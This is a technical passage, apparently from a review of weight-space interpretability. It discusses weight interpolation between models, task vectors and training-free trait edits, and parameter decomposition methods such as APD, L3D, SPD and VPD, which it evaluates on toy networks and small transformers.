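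Lines between networks have the same problem. Halfway between (1, 10) and (10, 1) are the weights (5.5, 5.5), which give y = 30.25x. The loss would rise sharply in the middle of this line even though both ends are the same function, so a bump between two trained networks doesn't show that they solve the task differently. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, a 2026 paper on joining independently trained transformers, addresses this by learning transformations that leave a network's function unchanged and applying them before drawing the line. It then measures the remaining barrier as

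max L(θ_λ) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

where θ_A and θ_B are the two sets of weights and the maximum is over points θ_λ on the line.

Researchers often normalise the direction of a sweep so that α measures a relative change. If w₁ increases by 10%, the output increases by 10% in both small networks. For a matrix W, they can scale the direction to have the same Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) as W. An α of 0.1 then changes the matrix by a tenth of its norm.

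Setting the step size as a fraction of the layer's norm works if someone rescales the whole layer, but not a single neuron. Suppose two neurons each have one incoming weight, equal to 1. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight by 10, and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 to compensate, raises the layer's norm from 1.4 to 10. Before this change, a step of 10% of the norm along the second neuron's weight raised that neuron's activity by 14%. After it, a 10% step doubles the activity. Normalising each neuron separately would solve this, but we would still have to work out which directions are worth testing.

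These effects are large in real language models. In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, Wang (2026) compared base models, which continue text, with the assistants that developers made from them by further training. In one block from each of three models, the attention weights of the two versions had a cosine similarity above 0.999. Wang then multiplied some of the assistant's weights by random factors between 0.5 and 2 and adjusted others to keep the function the same. This made the relative distance between the versions 7 to 23 times larger. In another test, randomly reordering the neurons of one block reduced the similarity of its MLP weights from about 1 to 0.002 but changed the block's output only by rounding error.

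### Lines between versions of a language model

A line between a base model and its assistant is easier to interpret, because both come from the same starting point and their neurons are already in the same order. Wang moved the weights in all the transformer blocks of several assistants towards those of their base models and measured the loss on Wikipedia text in nats. A rise of one nat means the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.7 on average. In four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, the loss fell steadily by a total of 0.04 to 0.09 nats. But it rose by about 2.7 nats in Llama-3.2-1B, and by 6.7 to 7.8 nats in versions of Qwen that had much more training on code or mathematics.

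These figures need some caution because the preprint's discussion still describes this experiment as future work. The sweep also moves only the blocks, so part of the larger rises could come from combining one model's blocks with another's input and output layers.

If the flat curves are correct, the loss on Wikipedia text hardly changes between a base model and its assistant, even though the two respond very differently to a request. Someone who measured only that loss might wrongly conclude that moving the weights along this direction has no effect.

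Points along such a line may also resemble real stages of training. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (January 2026) studies reinforcement learning in which a program can check the model's answers. The weights moved almost in straight lines during training. Even for weights that changed by more than 5%, a straight line explained over 70% of the variation on average. If this is typical, the midpoint of the line might be close to the model halfway through training, which is unlikely for a line that starts from random weights.

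### Directions chosen for a behaviour

The difference between a fine-tuned model and the original is called a task vector:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original

Ilharco and colleagues introduced task vectors in 2022. Adding a task vector τ to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model, subtracting it should weaken the behaviour learned in fine-tuning, and adding several task vectors should combine their effects.

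Task vectors avoid part of the rescaling problem. Suppose fine-tuning changes the weights from (1, 10) to (2, 10). The network halfway between them outputs 15x. If we rescale both networks in the same way, to (10, 1) and (20, 1), the halfway network still outputs 15x. The task vector changes length along with the weights, and α = 1 always gives the fine-tuned model. But the angle between two task vectors still depends on the scaling, so it is poor evidence that two tasks share a mechanism.

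A task vector also contains every change made by fine-tuning, including those the behaviour doesn't need. Some of those changes may create a mechanism the original model didn't have. If fine-tuning gave a polite model a new way to produce insults, the task vector would control insults perfectly, but we would learn nothing from it about how the original model worked.

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, build a similar direction without fine-tuning:

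1. Collect responses to prompts that encourage a trait, such as flattery, and to prompts that discourage it.
2. Average the activations for each set, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This is the steering vector s.
3. Choose a weight matrix W, usually the one that produces an attention layer's output, and calculate its average input μ.
4. Write W as a sum Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where the vᵢ are perpendicular input directions, the uᵢ are perpendicular output directions, and each σᵢ is a strength. This is the singular value decomposition.
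5. Replace W by W + αsqᵀ, where q = Σ sign(μ · vᵢ)σᵢvᵢ.

The matrix sqᵀ has rank one, so it can only move the output along the direction s. For an input v, the edit moves the output by α(q · v) along s. For the average input μ, this is αΣσᵢ|μ · vᵢ|, which is positive when α is, so the edit pushes towards the trait. Unlike ordinary steering, which adds the same vector every time, this edit varies with the input and can even reverse direction. The length of q equals the Frobenius norm of W, so α is the size of the change relative to W.

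Perin and colleagues tested this on three traits. A language model scored each trait from 0 to 100, and the researchers checked general ability with school mathematics problems, on which the unedited Llama scored 77%:

| Edit to Llama 3.1 | Trait before | Trait after, training-free | Trait after, fine-tuned | Maths, training-free | Maths, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add evil | 0 | 63 | 96 | 76% | 60% |
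| Add hallucination | 17 | 99 | 95 | 73% | 76% |
| Add sycophancy | 4 | 95 | 90 | 75% | 76% |
| Subtract evil | 95 | 0.5 | 9 | 77% | 76% |
| Subtract hallucination | 98 | 2 | 26 | 79% | 76% |
| Subtract sycophancy | 92 | 15 | 32 | 77% | 77% |

The scores before subtraction are high because the prompts told the model to show the trait. To add a trait, the researchers chose the setting with the highest trait score among those that kept the text reasonably coherent, and they reversed that setting to subtract it. The table therefore shows only selected points on each curve, and readers can infer little from them about the curve's overall shape.

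The effects also appeared on tests unlike the data used to build the edits, but were much smaller. On a test of moral judgement, Llama's score fell from 50 to 46 when the researchers added evil and rose to 55 when they subtracted it. Of 12 such results, 11 moved in the expected direction.

An edit can barely change a model's score on one test of general ability but sharply lower its score on another. When the researchers used another method based on fine-tuning to subtract hallucination from Llama, its score on a broad multiple-choice exam fell only from 68% to 64%, but its mathematics score fell from 77% to 0.3%. Combining edits can also do damage that the individual edits don't. Subtracting all three fine-tuned task vectors at once reduced the mathematics score to 33%, while the three training-free edits together left it at 79%.

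### Stronger is not always better

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) show more of the curve, but for activation steering instead of weight changes. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with coefficients from 1 to 20. Trait scores usually rose at first and then fell, while coherence and relevance declined throughout. Relevance averaged 44 out of 100 across all trials, compared with about 80 when they asked models to show the behaviour. A few formatting behaviours kept improving at higher strengths.

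The trait score may fall after its peak only because the text no longer makes sense, so the peak doesn't show that the model has a natural setting at that strength. Bas and Novak also found almost no correlation (−0.05) between how far apart a vector's positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked. Clear separation was a poor predictor of control for the refusal regions in Rumbelow's experiments too.

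Perin and colleagues' results can be used to check whether an edit is specific to its trait. In Qwen 2.5, subtracting the hallucination edit reduced the evil score from 70 to 0.02, slightly further than subtracting the evil edit did. It also reduced sycophancy from 65 to 7, compared with 3 for the sycophancy edit. In Llama, the hallucination edit was more selective. Subtracting it reduced the evil score from 95 to 26, while subtracting the evil edit reduced it to 0.5.

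One possible explanation is that the edit makes Qwen ignore instructions to show any trait. The edit would then suppress hallucination without affecting the process that normally produces it. This can't be the whole explanation for every edit, since subtracting evil reduced Qwen's hallucination score only from 80 to 70. Giving the edited model harmless instructions, such as to write like a pirate, would help test this explanation.

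### Comparing directions of equal length

Pushing far enough in any of many directions could change a model's behaviour, so a direction that works needs to be compared with pushes of the same length in other directions. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports this comparison for activations. The prompts gave ten examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. In a shuffled version, the translations were paired with the wrong words, so the examples no longer showed the task.

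They then built a function vector by finding the attention heads whose outputs on correct prompts help most when inserted into shuffled ones, and averaging those outputs. They added a multiple of this vector to the last token's activation at one layer. In the table below, a score of 0 means that the model's preference for the correct answer didn't improve, and 1 means that it improved as much as when they copied in the last token's activations from the correct prompt at that layer and every later one.

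| Change at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Three other structured directions, equal length | 0.61 to 0.67 | Between −0.32 and 0.09 |
| Random direction, equal length | 0.18 | Between −0.32 and 0.09 |
| Function vector, shortened to natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Activation copied from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |

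Llama responded only to the function vector for its task. Qwen responded to the three other structured directions at least as strongly as to its task's function vector. Two of those directions were differences between activations on correct and shuffled prompts for the same task, so their effect isn't surprising. The third was a function vector for a different task, and its effect is the real evidence that Qwen's response wasn't specific. The experiment covers one task and one layer per model, both chosen because steering worked well there, so it doesn't show how common nonspecific responses are.

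The last two rows of the table show that, even in Llama, steering didn't work by recreating the activation that the model normally has at that layer when it performs the task. The function vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between activations on correct and shuffled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. They had almost no effect when shortened to the length of that difference, and the exact activation from a correct prompt had almost no effect either. The normal computation may be spread over several tokens or layers, which this test wouldn't detect.

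The same control would be easy to apply to training-free task vectors, because replacing s with a random unit vector and keeping q gives a weight change with the same norm. Perin and colleagues' main experiments compare different ways of controlling the same trait, so they don't show how much effect a random direction would have. In Qwen, a random direction had much less effect than the other task's vector, so it would probably be too easy a control here as well. A steering vector for an unrelated trait would be a better comparison.

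### When control says something about the mechanism

Shih and colleagues also describe a case where control is much better evidence. They fine-tuned language models to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one, including a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then edited the activation at the token for this bit so that it encoded the opposite value, without changing the written text.

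If the model uses that activation as its record of the state, it should apply the next move to the edited value. It did so 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, the answer changed to match the new move. An edit that only pushed the model towards a particular answer wouldn't have this effect.

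Under the first set of rules, a function vector produced the intended next state 64% of the time, a success rate similar to the other edit's. But the changes made by the two methods had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25, and at most 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the subspace that the other edit used. Later layers might still convert one change into the other, but similar control of the output is poor evidence that the two methods work through the same mechanism.

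The state experiment is convincing because the explanation predicts how the effect of one edit should vary with the situation. An explanation of a weight direction can be tested in the same way. Suppose someone claims that subtracting d makes a model less sycophantic because d increases its deference to users' opinions. The edited model should disagree with users more often when they are wrong and continue to agree when they are right. If it starts contradicting correct statements too, d probably affects agreement in general.

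It also matters whether the original model already shows the behaviour. Llama's evil score was 0 before the edit, so raising it to 63 shows that changing the weights can produce evil responses, but the original model produced none to explain. Subtracting a direction from the weights of a model that does show the behaviour is more informative, as long as subtracting unrelated directions of equal length doesn't have the same effect and the model keeps its other abilities.

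A natural step size is harder to define for weights than for activations, because weights don't vary between inputs. Differences between versions of a model give a rough guide. Wang found that turning base models into assistants changed their weight matrices by about 0.6% to 16% of their norm on average, depending on the model. A training-free edit with α = 0.5 would be well outside that range. Norms are only a rough comparison, because a rank-one edit puts its whole change into one output direction, while fine-tuning spreads it over many.

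Even if a modest step along a direction changes one behaviour and little else, this shows only that the behaviour depends on the weights along that line. In the original model, the same behaviour may also depend on many other directions. This is one reason some researchers try to learn a whole set of weight directions, only a few of which should matter for any one input.

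## Splitting the weights into components, and tests on toy models

A sweep follows one direction that someone has already picked. Parameter decomposition looks for a whole set of directions, by writing the network's weights θ as a sum of parts:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each part has one entry for every weight in the network, so it can span several layers. For example, a language model might store the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered through many layers. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that a single part could still hold this fact, and that deleting the part should leave the output unchanged on any input that doesn't use the fact.

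They want the parts to have three properties:

- Faithfulness: the parts add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: each input needs as few parts as possible to produce the original output.
- Simplicity: each part spans few layers and has low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can take, so a rank-one matrix can only write along a single line.

Faithfulness here means parameter faithfulness, and on its own it settles nothing. The matrix diag(2, 3), which has 2 and 3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, doubles the first input and triples the second. Two of the infinitely many ways to split it are

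diag(2, 3) = diag(2, 0) + diag(0, 3)

diag(2, 3) = diag(1, 3) + diag(1, 0)

Both sums are exact. Suppose every input is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Then diag(2, 0) alone produces the output for (1, 0), and diag(0, 3) alone produces the output for (0, 1). But diag(1, 3) and diag(1, 0) each supply only half of the output for (1, 0), so that input needs both. Minimality therefore favours diag(2, 0) + diag(0, 3). Simplicity does too, because diag(1, 3) has rank two.

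The best split also depends on the data. If the inputs were (1, 1) and (1, −1), diag(2, 0) and diag(0, 3) would both be necessary every time. A better split, with a semicolon between the rows of each matrix, would be

[2, 0; 0, 3] = [1, 1; 1.5, 1.5] + [1, −1; −1.5, 1.5]

The matrix [1, 1; 1.5, 1.5] is enough to turn (1, 1) into (2, 3), and the other one is enough to turn (1, −1) into (2, −3). The same network now has different parts, so Apollo Research's worry that clusters of activations reflect the dataset applies to parts of the weights as well. Requiring the parts to add up to the network's weights limits which parts are possible, but it doesn't make them independent of the data.

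### Why an unneeded part should be removable by any amount

A decomposition can add up correctly, need only one part per input, and still be nonsense. The matrix diag(2, 3) is also the sum of these parts:

| Part | Matrix | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | [2, 7; 0, 5] | (2, 0) | (7, 5) |
| B | [4, 0; 1, 3] | (4, 1) | (0, 3) |
| R | [−4, −7; −1, −5] | (−4, −1) | (−7, −5) |

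A alone gives the right output for (1, 0), and B alone gives the right output for (0, 1). But the numbers 7, 5, 4 and 1 are arbitrary, and R is there only to cancel them. Braun and colleagues describe the general trick of taking any set of networks that each do one task and adding a last part that makes the parts sum to the original weights.

Removing the parts in different combinations shows that B and R do affect the calculation but cancel each other. For the input (1, 0), removing both leaves the correct output, (2, 0), while removing only B gives (−2, −1).

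Removing a part completely can also hide its effect. Take the network y = w₂ · relu(w₁x) with weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 0) and positive x, whose output is always 0. Split the weights into (0, 1) and (1, −1). Removing the part (1, −1) leaves the weights (0, 1), a different network that happens to output 0 as well, so the part seems to have no effect. But removing only half of it gives the weights (0.5, 0.5), and the output becomes 0.25x.

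Mechanistic faithfulness rules out both cases. For each input x, it requires

f(x; m₁P₁ + … + m_C P_C) ≈ f(x; θ)

whenever the multipliers m are 1 for the needed parts and anything from 0 to 1 for the others. There are infinitely many combinations of multipliers, so a training method can only approximate this requirement.

### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues published in January 2025, estimates the effect of removing each part from gradients. If f_o is one of the network's d outputs, the attribution of part c is

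A_c(x) = √( (1/d) Σ_o (∇f_o · P_c)² )

where the gradient is with respect to the weights. APD keeps the k parts with the largest attributions, adds them up to get a reduced set of weights κ(x), and runs the network again with κ(x) in place of θ. It then adjusts the parts to lower the loss

‖θ − Σ_c P_c‖² + β D(f(x; θ), f(x; κ(x))) + α Σ |λ|^p

The distance D compares the two outputs. The last sum is over the singular values λ of the selected parts' matrices, with p below 1. It favours low rank because two singular values of 0.5 add more to it than a single value of 1. For some networks, Braun and colleagues also trained the reduced network to match some of the original's hidden activations, because it might otherwise produce the same output by a different calculation.

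Researchers choose the constant α, which sets how finely APD divides the network, much as they choose k in k-means. Braun and colleagues derive it from the number of bits needed to describe the parts an input uses. Naming one of C parts takes log₂C bits, and each unit of its rank takes another α bits. If two rank-one parts always act together, describing them separately takes 2 log₂C + 2α bits, while describing them as one rank-two part takes log₂C + 2α. With 1,024 parts, merging the pair shortens the description by 10 bits. But merging adds α unnecessary bits for every input that needs only one of them. At α = 0, everything merges back into the original network, and when α is very large, every part has rank one.

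Attributions are the weakest part of APD, because a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. If one part supplies the whole of a 10-point gap between two attention scores, the favoured token gets 99.995% of the attention, and removing the part would cut that to 50%. But the softmax is nearly flat at such a large gap, so the gradient predicts a drop of about 0.05 percentage points. APD could easily leave out a part like this, and would then train other parts to replace it.

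APD also takes a lot of memory, since every part is as large as the network. Splitting a network with a million weights into 1,000 parts would mean storing a billion numbers.

### Local Loss Landscape Decomposition

In April 2025, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, took a different route. Their method, L3D, decomposes gradients and leaves the weights themselves whole:

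1. Pair each input x with a reference output y, which is the network's output on another input chosen at random.
2. Compute the gradient G of the distance D(f(x; θ), y) with respect to the weights.
3. Multiply G by a learned matrix V_in to get one coefficient for each candidate direction.
4. Keep the largest 10% of the coefficients across a batch and set the others to zero.
5. Multiply by a second learned matrix, V_out, to rebuild the gradient.

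Training minimises the relative error

‖G − V_out Λ V_in G‖ / ‖G‖

where Λ does the selecting in step 4. The columns of V_out are the directions, which Chrisman and colleagues call subnetworks. Their choice of a random reference avoids some problems with a fixed one. The average output, for instance, might be unlike anything the network really produces.

Quanta Discovery from Gradients puts each prediction in a single cluster. L3D improves on this by letting a gradient be a sum of several directions. But the directions don't have to add up to the weights, so L3D doesn't aim at parameter faithfulness. It also can't distinguish a direction from its opposite.

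The matrix diag(2, 3) illustrates the difference. Suppose the only inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and D is squared error. For (1, 0), the reference output that gives a non-zero gradient is (0, 3), and the gradient is proportional to [2, 0; −3, 0]. L3D would find that direction, although the original matrix has a zero where the direction has −3. The direction shows how to move one output towards the other. It correctly identifies the weights that affect the output for (1, 0), but it isn't part of the calculation that the network performs.

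### Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

Two months later, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, returned to decomposing the weights and replaced the attributions with actual ablations. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix W into rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

A subcomponent takes the dot product of its layer's input a with v_c and outputs u_c multiplied by the resulting number, v_c · a. A 1,000 × 50 matrix has 50,000 entries, but a rank-one piece of it takes only 1,050 numbers to store. The number of subcomponents can exceed the rank of W.

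For each subcomponent, a tiny separate network takes v_c · a and predicts a causal importance g_c(x) between 0 and 1. SPD then draws a random number r_c between 0 and 1 and multiplies the subcomponent by

m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) r_c

If the importance is 1, the subcomponent stays whole. If it is 0, SPD may keep any fraction of it, and if it is 0.95, SPD removes at most 5%. The full loss is

‖W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ‖² + β₁D₁ + β₂D₂ + β₃ Σ_c |g_c(x)|^p

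with the first and last terms summed over all the matrices, and the first divided by the number of weights. D₁ is the change in output when SPD ablates every matrix at once. D₂ is the average change when it ablates one matrix at a time, which gives a less noisy training signal. The last term pushes importances towards zero. Without it, the predictors could give every subcomponent an importance of 1 and nothing would ever change.

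This design also handles backup mechanisms better than ablating one component at a time. If a network has two copies of a mechanism, SPD often weakens both at once, so it can't give both an importance of 0 without damaging the output. It could still give one copy an importance of 1 and the other 0, even though the original network runs both.

Random ablation can miss damaging combinations, however. Suppose 100 supposedly unneeded subcomponents each move the output by 1, half up and half down, so they cancel. Random multipliers would typically shift the output by about 3, while removing just the 50 that push down would shift it by 50. SPD would practically never draw that combination. An adversarial search for the most damaging combination would be a stricter test.

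Researchers also have to group the subcomponents into mechanisms, because a mechanism of higher rank, or one that spans several layers, consists of several subcomponents that are important on the same inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues grouped them by eye in their toy models and say that larger networks will need an algorithm.

### Five features in two dimensions

Researchers tested all three methods on a standard toy model of superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. The network has five inputs, of which few are active at a time, squeezes them into two dimensions, and tries to recover them:

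x̂ = relu(WᵀWx + b)

The five columns of W point to the corners of a regular pentagon. If they have length 1 and only the first input is active, the five outputs before adding b are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A negative b can push the 0.31s below zero, and the relu function then sets all the negative values to zero. The output therefore depends only on the active input's own column, which makes the five columns natural candidates for the network's mechanisms. Singular value decomposition can't find them, because it splits a rank-two matrix into at most two parts.

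Braun and colleagues and Bushnaq and colleagues matched each column of W to the part whose corresponding column was most similar, and measured the average cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths:

| Network | Cosine, APD | Length, APD | Cosine, SPD | Length, SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

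APD's columns point in the right direction but are about a tenth too short in the smaller network, an error called shrinkage. It happens because APD's simplicity penalty penalises large singular values. The parts still add up to W, so the missing length must be in other parts. SPD penalises a subcomponent's importance rather than its size, so its penalty does not push subcomponents to shrink.

These scores don't show that a method has separated the columns, because an undivided copy of W would score exactly 1 on both, with each column matching itself. The scores are better evidence of separation for SPD, whose subcomponents are rank-one matrices. All the columns of a rank-one matrix are parallel, so one subcomponent can't match columns that point in different directions. For APD, the evidence of separation comes from plots of the individual parts.

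APD was also hard to train in the five-feature case. Braun and colleagues had to compute the attributions from the decomposed network instead of the original, a change that didn't help elsewhere. They blame the difficulty on heavy interference between features that share only two dimensions.

L3D found five directions almost parallel to the right ones, with a relative error of 19%. Moving the weights along one of the directions it found mostly changed the output for the corresponding feature, and moving them far enough switched that feature off.

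### An identity matrix in the middle

An SAE with a larger dictionary can split the same circle into more arcs. To test whether parameter decomposition avoids this splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a 2 × 2 identity matrix, which changes nothing, between the two halves of the toy model. An SAE-like method could describe the identity as five operations, one for each feature. SPD used only two of the 20 available subcomponents for the identity, and again found the five columns of W. APD failed on this network.

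Five parts, one per feature, wouldn't work because the parts must add up to the 2 × 2 identity. If a rank-one part sends its feature's vector to itself, its diagonal entries sum to 1. The diagonal entries of five such parts would therefore sum to 5, but those of the identity sum to 2.

The two subcomponents that SPD found add up to the identity, but so do many other pairs of rank-one matrices. Only the sum describes what the network does, so labeling each subcomponent separately would imply a distinction that isn't in the network.

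### A hundred functions in fifty neurons

The two papers also share a network that is supposed to compute

yᵢ = xᵢ + relu(xᵢ)

for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. Each input is active 1% of the time. The network shares neurons between functions, so a list of neurons doesn't separate them.

APD found parts that each computed one of the 100 functions. Braun and colleagues tested these parts by removing half of them at random, either keeping or removing the parts responsible for the active inputs. Removing only unrelated parts barely changed the output in most cases, while removing responsible parts made it much worse. But some parts also helped compute a second function, so removing an apparently unrelated part sometimes caused a large error.

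Much of this trouble came from the number of parts that APD keeps for each example. On average, one of the 100 inputs is active, and APD at first kept an average of one part per example to match. Some batches contain more active inputs than that, which made APD more likely to put two functions in one part. Raising the average number of parts to 1.28 reduced this problem, but batches then usually had more parts than active inputs, and APD spread single functions over several parts. Limiting every part to rank one in each layer avoided most of both problems in a two-layer version of the network.

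SPD doesn't need this number, and its results differed from APD's for one of the two matrices. Both methods split the matrix that feeds the neurons into one piece per function. For the matrix that carries the neurons' results to the output, APD found about 100 pieces, one per function, whereas SPD found 50 subcomponents that were nearly all important at the same time, which makes them a single part of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that SPD's answer is right and that APD's is wrong because the number of active parts was poorly chosen. SPD's subcomponents match the original neurons' contributions more closely than APD's do, don't mix in second functions, and fit the predictions of a mathematical theory that was unpublished at the time.

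They are probably right, but the disagreement weakens the claim that researchers knew this network's mechanisms in advance. Bushnaq and colleagues say they were originally unsure which answer was correct. SPD can also produce something like APD's answer. When they raised β₃, which controls the pressure towards low importance, the output matrix split into roughly one subcomponent per function. Some importances then fell well below 1 and the output became less accurate, which is a reason to reject that setting. When β₃ was too low, several subcomponents of the input matrix responded to the same function.

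The count of 100 pieces in the input matrix is weaker evidence than it seems, because SPD had exactly 100 subcomponents available for each matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues got better evidence from deeper networks, where they spread the neurons over two or three layers and gave SPD 400 or 500 subcomponents per matrix. SPD still found one group per function, 100 in the two-layer network and 102 in the three-layer one, which had 102 inputs. But its results on these networks varied with the random starting point. APD had managed two layers, though with more mixed parts than in the one-layer network, and had struggled with three.

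### Networks with a known answer

Researchers know what task a trained network performs, but they can only infer how. Braun and colleagues therefore also wrote a network's weights by hand, so that they would know its correct parts with certainty. The network has two layers and computes four wavy functions, each with its own ten neurons, and a control input switches each function on or off.

APD did worse here than on most of the trained networks. Small changes to its settings led to very different results, and Braun and colleagues present one selected run out of many. In that run, the parts with the largest attributions reproduced all four functions almost perfectly. But some parts contained weights that the original network doesn't have, and some output weights were in the wrong part. So the parts can contain errors even when their output matches almost perfectly and they are required to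 sum to the network's weights.

Braun and colleagues suggest that APD may have performed poorly because this network was written by hand rather than trained. They also suspect the simplicity penalty, which measures rank separately in each layer and so discourages a part from having a few weights in a layer of its own. If the penalty is the cause, APD could also perform poorly on real mechanisms that span layers. Bushnaq and colleagues' experiments don't include the hand-written network, which would be the clearest test.

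The toy models that Chrisman and colleagues built for L3D fall in between. One model, with five hidden neurons, learned to multiply ten inputs by a known table of coefficients. L3D found one direction per input with an error of 6.4%, and the coefficients calculated from these directions closely matched the true ones (r² = 0.92).

A second toy model had 30 inputs in six groups of five, with the inputs in each group always active together. L3D had eight directions available and used six, one per group, as expected. But this result again shows the problem of dependence on data, because the task treats all 30 inputs separately and only the dataset groups them. Chrisman and colleagues also expected each group to need a direction of rank five, yet rank-one directions reconstructed the gradients nearly as well, so good reconstruction couldn't establish the mechanism's rank.

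The hardest toy model was a network with four hidden layers that squares five numbers. L3D found a direction for each number but had an error of 32%. Much of the error probably comes from a setting that limited L3D to 10% of its five directions on average, or half a direction per input. With only three directions, L3D found three of the five functions.

Chrisman and colleagues worried that gradients would be misleading in this network because squaring is nonlinear. But moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the output associated with that direction, and other outputs changed noticeably only after large moves. This is encouraging for L3D, although computing five independent squares is a simple task.

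### Whether success on toy models carries over

Of these methods, SPD has the strongest case for being trusted on unfamiliar networks. Without being given the number of mechanisms or which inputs belonged together, it found more mechanisms than a matrix has dimensions, found mechanisms spread over three layers, and left most of its spare subcomponents unused. In existing theories of how networks could compute in superposition, mechanisms also add together in the weights, as parameter decomposition assumes. SPD's central test, removing the supposedly unneeded parts, works just as well when the network's true mechanisms are unknown.

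However, the researchers knew what a good answer looked like when they chose the settings. Braun and colleagues say that APD often needed extensive tuning to find the correct solution. SPD needed less, but β₃ still had to be in the right range. In an unfamiliar network, nobody could tell that a setting had produced 100 pieces where there should be one. The output error gives some guidance, but some increase is normal because unneeded parts still cause a little interference, and it isn't obvious how much of an increase to allow.

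The toy tasks fit the methods' assumptions unusually well. Except in the network with grouped inputs, their inputs are independent and rarely active, so different inputs need different weights. In text, many features occur together. If two mechanisms are nearly always needed on the same inputs, minimality gives little reason to separate them, however differently they work. The trained toy networks also don't carry out their tasks exactly. The network with 50 neurons returned about 1.6 when it should have returned 2, so the 100 functions in the task only approximately describe what it computes.

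Using toy models to reject a method therefore seems reasonable, but success on them is weak evidence about any particular decomposition of a larger network. The identity matrix and the hand-written network each exposed a different failure of APD that would have been hard to notice in a language model.

Bushnaq and colleagues propose testing SPD in larger networks on matrices whose correct decomposition is known. A researcher could insert an identity matrix into a language model and check that SPD recovers it as a single high-rank part. SPD should also split the matrix that turns tokens into activations into one part for each token in the vocabulary. These tests would help researchers choose β₃, but the right value for a planted identity matrix may be wrong for a rare mechanism that barely affects the output. Planting mechanisms of different sizes, some of them rarely active, would show how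 small a mechanism can be before SPD misses it.

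## Weight components in language models under ablation

Nobody knows how many mechanisms a language model contains, so a decomposition of one has to be judged by how well it holds up under ablation. Christensen and Smith made an early attempt at such a decomposition in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (November 2025), applying SPD to a tiny transformer and then to GPT-2 small.

The tiny transformer had two layers with one attention head each. It read 64 tokens, with one special token appearing once earlier in the sequence and again at the end, and had to predict the token that had followed its first appearance. This task requires an induction circuit. SPD used one subcomponent in each query, key and value matrix, except for the second layer's value matrix, where it used 11. That matrix has to carry the identity of one token out of 128, which needs more than one dimension. The decomposed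 model's outputs matched the original's almost exactly, but its first-layer attention patterns differed. The KL divergence between the two sets of patterns (a measure of how far apart probability distributions are, with 0 meaning identical) was 0.385. The mismatch may lie at positions that the task never uses, but comparing outputs can't show whether it does.

Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. With so little data, most of the model's weights are unused, and a decomposition can add a new shortcut to them, such as a few subcomponents in the last layer that just output "golf". This happened often. To counter it, they swapped in the decomposed weights for a random subset of layers at a time and left the other layers unchanged, so that a shortcut couldn't depend on the rest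 of the decomposition.

Ninety-six subcomponents were active. Two in the first MLP layer responded only to Bryant's name and one only to "Woods". Removing either athlete's directions from GPT-2's own weights made the model much less likely to predict that athlete's sport and hardly affected its prediction for the other athlete. The edited model still output "Tiger Woods" when prompted for the most famous athlete in golf.

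Christensen and Smith conclude that the first layer may store these facts. But they also show that deleting the entire layer where editing the Bryant fact works best doesn't remove the fact, so a successful edit doesn't show where a model stores something. This applies to their own edit too, and they can't run the same check on the first layer because deleting it destroys the model.

### Ablations chosen to do the most harm

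In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed all the attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model they had trained on text from The Pile. The model has 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the table that turns tokens into activations. Their method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and learned causal importances but differs from SPD in a few ways.

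VPD adds a remainder component to each weight matrix:

Δ = W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

With Δ included, the parts add up to the original weights by definition. Since Δ can have any rank, a decomposition could put the whole network in it. VPD prevents this by penalising Δ's size and by fixing its importance at 0, which means the output must stay about the same when Δ is removed.

VPD's ablations are also harsher than SPD's. SPD randomly draws the number r_c, which sets how much of an unimportant subcomponent stays on. VPD does this too, but it also searches for the most damaging values of r_c, using gradient ascent on the KL divergence between the original and altered outputs. To save computation during training, it carries these values over from one batch to the next and updates them by a few steps each time. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without this search, they could afterwards find ablations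 of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that made the output worse than random.

The last main change is a penalty on how often a subcomponent is important. Two mechanisms that write in the same direction can merge into one rank-one matrix:

u v_Aᵀ + u v_Bᵀ = u(v_A + v_B)ᵀ

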